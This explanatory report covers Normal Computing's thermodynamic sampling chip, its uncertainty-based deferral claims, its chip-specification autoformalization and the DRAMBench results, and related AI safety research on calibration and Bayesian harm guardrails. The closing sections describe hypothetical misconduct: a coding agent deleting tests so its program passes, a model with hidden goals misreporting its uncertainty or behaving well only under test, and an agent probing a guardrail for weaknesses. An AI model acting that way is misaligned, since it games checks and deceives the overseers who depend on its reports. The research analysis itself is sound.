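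CN101 samples with a method called the lattice random walk, which moves each variable up or down by a fixed amount and uses the slope of the log probability only to bias the direction. The usual sampling rule instead takes a step along the slope and adds random noise. If the step size ε is 0.02 and the slope is 3, the lattice method moves the variable by 0.2, upwards with a probability of 65% and downwards with 35%. The average move is 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.06, which equals ε times the slope, as in the usual rule. A circuit for this needs only a biased coin flip and an addition. *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) listed dedicated hardware as future work that "could unlock many orders of magnitude speedup".

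The lattice method's fixed step also makes it less sensitive to bad slope estimates. When a sampler estimates the slope from a small batch of data, an occasional estimate is so wrong that the usual rule can take a much too large step. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) tested the method in software on Bayesian posteriors in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*. They measured KL divergence, a mismatch score that is 0 when the samples fit the true posterior perfectly. On a 20-parameter regression with batches of eight data points, the lattice method scored 6.1 and the usual rule 19.9 at the larger of two step sizes. When each batch contained all 1,000 points, the two were nearly equal. On a breast-cancer dataset, the lattice method usually did better, but the usual rule did better at the middle step size with batches of eight or more cases.

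Mensch and colleagues also trained a small Bayesian classifier for film reviews on top of a frozen language model. At step sizes too large for the usual rule, the lattice method gave better-calibrated predictions than a modified rule that caps extreme slopes, with almost the same accuracy. A technique that suits the company's hardware can therefore improve calibration, at least on a small problem. But the improvement came from the algorithm, which gives the same benefit on an ordinary computer.

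### What is known about CN101's performance

Normal Computing finished the design of CN101 in June 2025 and ran the first test on the manufactured chip that August. In its announcement that month, the company wrote of "achieving up to 1000×" energy efficiency on selected AI and scientific tasks. It also said that benchmarking was about to begin, so the figure was a projection. Guillaume Verdon, chief executive of the rival company Extropic, made similar claims in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, where he claimed gains of about 100-fold in niche applications and up to 10,000-fold in specific cases.

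On 19 December 2025 Normal Computing posted a video of what it called "early bring-up results", meaning the first checks that a new chip works. The text of the post gives no figures for speed, energy or accuracy. In May 2026 the company still promised, in the headline of its chip product page, *NORMAL ASICs*, to reduce AI energy consumption by 1000×, but said further down the page that benchmarking "will validate performance". Its target date for video generation had also slipped, from late 2027 or early 2028 in the 2025 announcement to 2029 on the product page. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine reported that outside experts had not yet assessed CN101.

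Much of the money for this work comes from ARIA, the British research funder. Normal Computing announced in October 2024 that ARIA had selected it for a programme with a total budget of £50 million across all participants. ARIA has an interest in the project's success, but its March 2026 account is more careful than the company's. In it, ARIA describes the 1000× gain as the target of a roadmap on which CN101 is the first step, and calls the successful test "only an early signal". ARIA also leaves open whether thermodynamic systems can "maintain useful signals as they grow in size", and at what point noise begins to degrade the computation.

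Independent commentators have similar doubts about scale. In *Silicon meets serendipity*, a trade article on CN101, Harold expected scaling the approach to large models and fitting it into existing computer systems to be a long-term challenge. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory who simulates thermodynamic computers, told Quanta Magazine that the designs so far are "only as capable as the small digital neural networks of around 1990". Whitelam thought larger circuits and more training should improve on this, but said it "remains to be seen".

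The Bayesian language models in the company's reliability argument are far too large for CN101. Each copy in the Llama 3 experiment had 218 million adjustable parameters, about 850,000 times the number of variables the chip can hold. Belateche expects production chips to hold tens of thousands of variables. Each step in sampling a neural network also needs the slope, and calculating it takes a pass through the network and back, which requires far more computation than generating the noise. A chip would have to make that calculation more efficient as well. A more realistic use for hardware of this size may be the arrangement in the two-moons test, where a digital computer runs the network and the noisy circuit samples only a small Bayesian layer at the end.

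## Acting on uncertainty in the company's products and in AI safety research

The usual way to act on an uncertainty score is deferral, in which a system passes a case to a person when the score exceeds a threshold.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

In a hypothetical case, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Its operator sends the 200 most uncertain answers to an expert, who corrects 140 errors. The other 800 answers still contain 60 errors, an error rate of 7.5%, compared with 20% for the original 1,000. If the operator had picked 200 answers at random, the expert would have caught only about 40 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 20%.

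The system made the remaining 60 errors with high confidence, so the expert never sees them. A lower threshold would catch some of them but give the expert more to review, and the most confident hallucinations would be the last to be flagged. The example also assumes that the expert catches every error they review. An expert who missed a fifth of the 140 errors would let another 28 through, for a total of 88.

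The numbers in this example are realistic for current methods. Treated as a crude two-level score, the decision to defer has an AUROC of 0.81, close to what Manchingal and colleagues found for total uncertainty on free answers.

Normal Computing promised this kind of behaviour in its assistants Adam and Eve. Adam was to work as a hardware engineer, writing tests from chip specifications, and Eve as a service technician, recommending repairs from manuals and past job records. The company wrote that the assistants would show a confidence level for each recommendation, for the suspected cause of a fault and for the underlying documents. It published no error rates or calibration figures with these promises and cited no outside audit, so a buyer can't tell how many cases the assistants pass on or how often they are wrong about the rest. In March 2025 Sbahi and colleagues linked to a customer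 case study, but they claimed it showed hardware getting to market faster, not fewer errors.

An assistant that defers uncertain cases also needs qualified engineers to handle them. Sbahi told Celesta Capital in 2024 that most of Normal Computing's partners needed 10 to 20 times as many qualified test engineers as they had, and that the company wanted to multiply the capacity of existing staff by 10 to 100. These aims limit how often an assistant can defer. If a deferred case takes an engineer as long as it did before, an assistant that defers a fifth of its cases can multiply the engineer's output by five at most. A hundredfold gain would require it to defer no more than 1%.

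### Checking chips against a formal model

The company's later software, Normal EDA, seeks reliability in a different way, by using autoformalization to build a formal (mathematical) model of a chip's specification and deriving tests from it. Engineers use such tests to check, before production, that the design does what the specification requires. Traditionally, they read hundreds of pages of text, tables and timing diagrams and write the tests by hand. For a September 2025 demonstration, Normal Computing described a proprietary formal language, NormML, and said the system flags inconsistencies before the design reaches a simulator.

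When a specification has gaps, Normal EDA infers the likely behaviour and writes tests for it, which engineers can then correct or approve. Normal Computing states that the software "does not explicitly issue 'incompleteness' warnings". This differs from how Adam and Eve were supposed to handle doubt. For quality control, engineers grade a sample of the output, and their grades train an AI system that scores the rest. The company gives no accuracy figure for that system.

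A formal check can prove that a design agrees with the formal model, but not that the formal model agrees with the original specification. Suppose the specification requires a chip to wait at least 14 nanoseconds between two commands, but the language model writes 12 in the formal model. A design that waits 13 nanoseconds will pass the check and still violate the specification. If the language model had written 16, a correct design that waits 14 would fail, and an engineer would probably investigate. Engineers are therefore more likely to notice a translation that is too strict than one that is too lax and lets faults through.

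The links from each test back to the specification help an engineer spot a wrong number. They help less when the translation leaves out a requirement, because no test links to it. Even complete test coverage of the formal model would miss that requirement.

This limitation matters for the company's most ambitious plan. Sbahi and colleagues scheduled a product for 2028 in which AI "revises its own design specifications". They called it a "safe recursive self-improvement step", but their short description does not explain what would make it safe. A check against the specification would offer little protection, because the AI would be rewriting the specification.

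### How well AI translates memory specifications

Public evidence about the translation step comes from DRAMBench, a benchmark that Normal Computing built with Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, and the University of Würzburg. In *Autoformalizing Memory Device Specifications with Agents*, Ernst, Saberi and colleagues (2026) wrote formal models by hand for 13 standards for DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Each model took hours to days. The DDR2 specification from 2003 has 128 pages, and the DDR5 specification from 2020 has 496.

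Each formal model is a timed Petri net, a network in which tokens mark the chip's current state and commands move the tokens. A command is legal only if the right tokens are in place and enough time has passed since earlier commands. For instance, a chip can read data only after another command has opened the relevant row of memory cells and a minimum delay has passed.

An AI agent read each specification, wrote a Petri net and ran its own checks on it. Ernst and colleagues then scored the result in two ways:

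- The Jaccard index compares the four-command sequences that the two models allow, ignoring timing. It is the number of sequences that both allow, divided by the number that at least one allows. If each allows 100 sequences and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67.
- Timing recall is the share of the handwritten model's timing rules that the agent reproduced exactly. It does not penalize extra rules, so an agent could invent some and still score 1.

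Ernst and colleagues conjecture that sequences of four commands are enough to establish that two models agree on the order of commands, provided the models meet certain conditions. They have not published a full proof, but when they injected more than 1,000 faults into correct models, sequences of at most four commands exposed every fault.

With an example Petri net to work from, the agent produced perfect command structures for HBM2, DDR2, DDR3 and DDR4. Without an example, it came close on DDR2 and scored above 0.5 on the more complex LPDDR5, but did much worse on DDR5. In one failure that Ernst and colleagues analysed, the Jaccard index was about 0.20 and timing recall about 0.15. The agent had left out a whole group of read and write commands. It had also written most of the timing rules so that they were inactive, a dangerously lax mistranslation "allowing violations to pass undetected".

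Hallucination also affected the agent's checking. When the agent had an example, its Petri nets sometimes got worse the longer it worked, which Ernst and colleagues attributed to "hallucinated tests and verification procedures". The study tested Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Ernst explained in a post for Fraunhofer IESE that the benchmark's makers withhold the newest standards from the public version to keep them out of training data, so that the benchmark stays useful as models improve.

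DRAMBench does not measure uncertainty, but its repeated runs suggest an obvious way to do so. Ernst and colleagues ran each configuration three times and found substantial differences between runs. Comparing several translations of the same specification could expose doubtful passages, much as asking a question repeatedly exposes doubtful answers, and a company could send the points of disagreement to an engineer. Ernst and colleagues did not report whether this would have caught the DDR5 failure. The method is worth testing because a customer with a new chip has no handwritten model to score the translation against.

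The company's customer figures describe adoption and speed, but they don't show how often the commercial product's generated tests are right. SiliconANGLE's *Normal Computing raises $50M to tackle the soaring energy demands of AI* (2026) relayed the company's claim that half of the world's ten largest chip-design firms use Normal EDA, without naming any of them. In the same article, Sbahi said the product gets custom chips to market twice as fast.

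### Calibration as a safety problem

AI safety researchers had listed calibration as a research problem before Normal Computing existed. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They placed calibration and the detection of unusual inputs under monitoring, which is meant to help people notice hazards. They wanted detectors that could trigger a fail-safe and alert a person, but warned that too many false alarms would tire operators. They also thought calibration was hardest on data unlike the training data. The Llama 3 test with Samoan text belongs to this line of work.

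Other safety researchers want to use a posterior for something more ambitious, which is to limit the chance that an AI agent causes harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and can block it. The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, weighted by Bayes' rule, and each theory gives its own probability that the action will cause harm. An invented case with three theories shows how this works:

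| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 10% |
| C | 0.05 | 90% |

The weighted average is 7.7%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 8% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which uses the risk estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. With α at 0.1, it keeps A and B, estimates the risk at 10% and blocks the action. With α at 0.04, it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 90%.

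They prove that this estimate will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never fall below the true chance of harm, provided that:

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

The theorem requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. The smaller that prior, the more cautious the guardrail must be. If the prior is one in a million and the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α has to be below 0.00000005. At that level, even a very implausible theory can block an action.

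The same difficulty appeared in the paper's experiment, a simulated game with ten possible actions and 1,024 possible reward patterns. The agent's goal was to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the agent died often. With α in between, the guardrail performed roughly like one that used the simple weighted average. The cautious rule has a guarantee that averaging lacks, but it had no clear practical advantage in this game.

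### What the safety proposals need

The company's experiments provide little of what such a guardrail requires. The most basic difference is that Normal Computing estimates a posterior distribution over a network's parameters, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls for one over causal explanations of the world. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses them to answer questions, without pursuing goals of its own. The paper explicitly contrasts this approach with earlier Bayesian work on network weights.

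The guardrail also needs a definition of harm and some evidence about which situations are harmful. Disagreement about the next word, as in the Llama 3 experiment, does not directly measure the chance that an action will injure someone.

Small ensembles are also a problem because a cautious guardrail must find theories that are plausible but unlikely. If a dangerous theory has a posterior probability of 5%, ten independent samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Faster sampling hardware could help by drawing many more samples. In 2025, however, Bengio and colleagues preferred to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities directly, because Markov chain Monte Carlo can be "very slow and inaccurate". The 2024 paper acknowledged that such sampling could complement a trained network, so faster hardware might still help, but someone would have to show that it works on theories of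 the world and not only on small Gaussian problems.

A guardrail must also withstand an agent that looks for its weak points. The 2024 paper lists this as an unsolved problem, along with specifying harm in ordinary language and correcting for errors in the estimated probabilities. Normal Computing's tests used ordinary text and toy data, and no opponent tried to produce a falsely low uncertainty score.

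### A calibrated system can still have the wrong goal

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly and how well it signals its mistakes. A reliable system may still not be aligned, meaning that it may not pursue the goals people intend. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would have low uncertainty about this plan, because the plan will succeed, so a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would not send this one.

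Averaging over copies may not help, because copies that start from the same trained model could share its wrong goal and agree on the same bad action. A system with a hidden goal might also misreport its uncertainty or behave well only during tests. Researchers at LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, found that language models could detect and locate noise added to their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. They discuss the possibility that such noise could reveal to a model that it is in training.

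Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that carefully calibrated inference "does not prevent an AI from exhibiting deception and bias". A model that imitates people can be well calibrated about what someone would write, even when that statement is false. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to estimate whether the statement is true instead.

A later paper tackles hidden goals more directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define honesty as being "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so calibration is only one part of it. They would label most training text as claims that somebody made, and would never reward the predictor for what its predictions bring about. Their main theorem is:

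chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a hundredfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both R and C should be small, but their argument depends on assumptions about training, and they have not yet specified an algorithm for labelling the text. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

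### Safetywashing and the case for deferral

Confusing reliability with alignment can also make ordinary technical progress look like progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses its title word to mean presenting improvements in general capability as advances in safety. The paper compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that more capable models tended to score higher on many of the benchmarks. It identifies public relations as one motive for safetywashing.

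The result for calibration depends on how it is measured. Across chat models, root-mean-square calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, had a correlation of only 20% with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it mixes calibration with accuracy. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident. In a simple right-or-wrong version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09.

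These findings partly support Normal Computing's original case, because they show that calibration can be separate from a model's general capability. They also show why the company's claims need figures. Sbahi named no measure for the better calibration he claimed in 2024, so nobody can tell whether it improved independently of capability. The company's newer goal of making AI cheaper and less energy-intensive would not count as safety progress by Ren and colleagues' standard, since it would help safe and unsafe systems alike.

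That judgement applies a general argument to the company. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, and Bengio's papers concern methods, so neither assesses Normal Computing. It is unclear whether safety researchers have examined the company's claims directly.

Deferral still has value despite the objection about hidden goals. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people can prevent many hazards if they know when to override a system, but may otherwise trust it too much and give up control. Bengio and colleagues also treated overconfidence as a danger in 2025. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that arbitrarily picks the other will ignore a serious risk.

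The 2026 theorem also does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Deferral is meant to catch these mistakes. For example, an assistant with no hidden goals could still misread a timing diagram, and an engineer would be more likely to correct the error if the assistant flagged its doubt.
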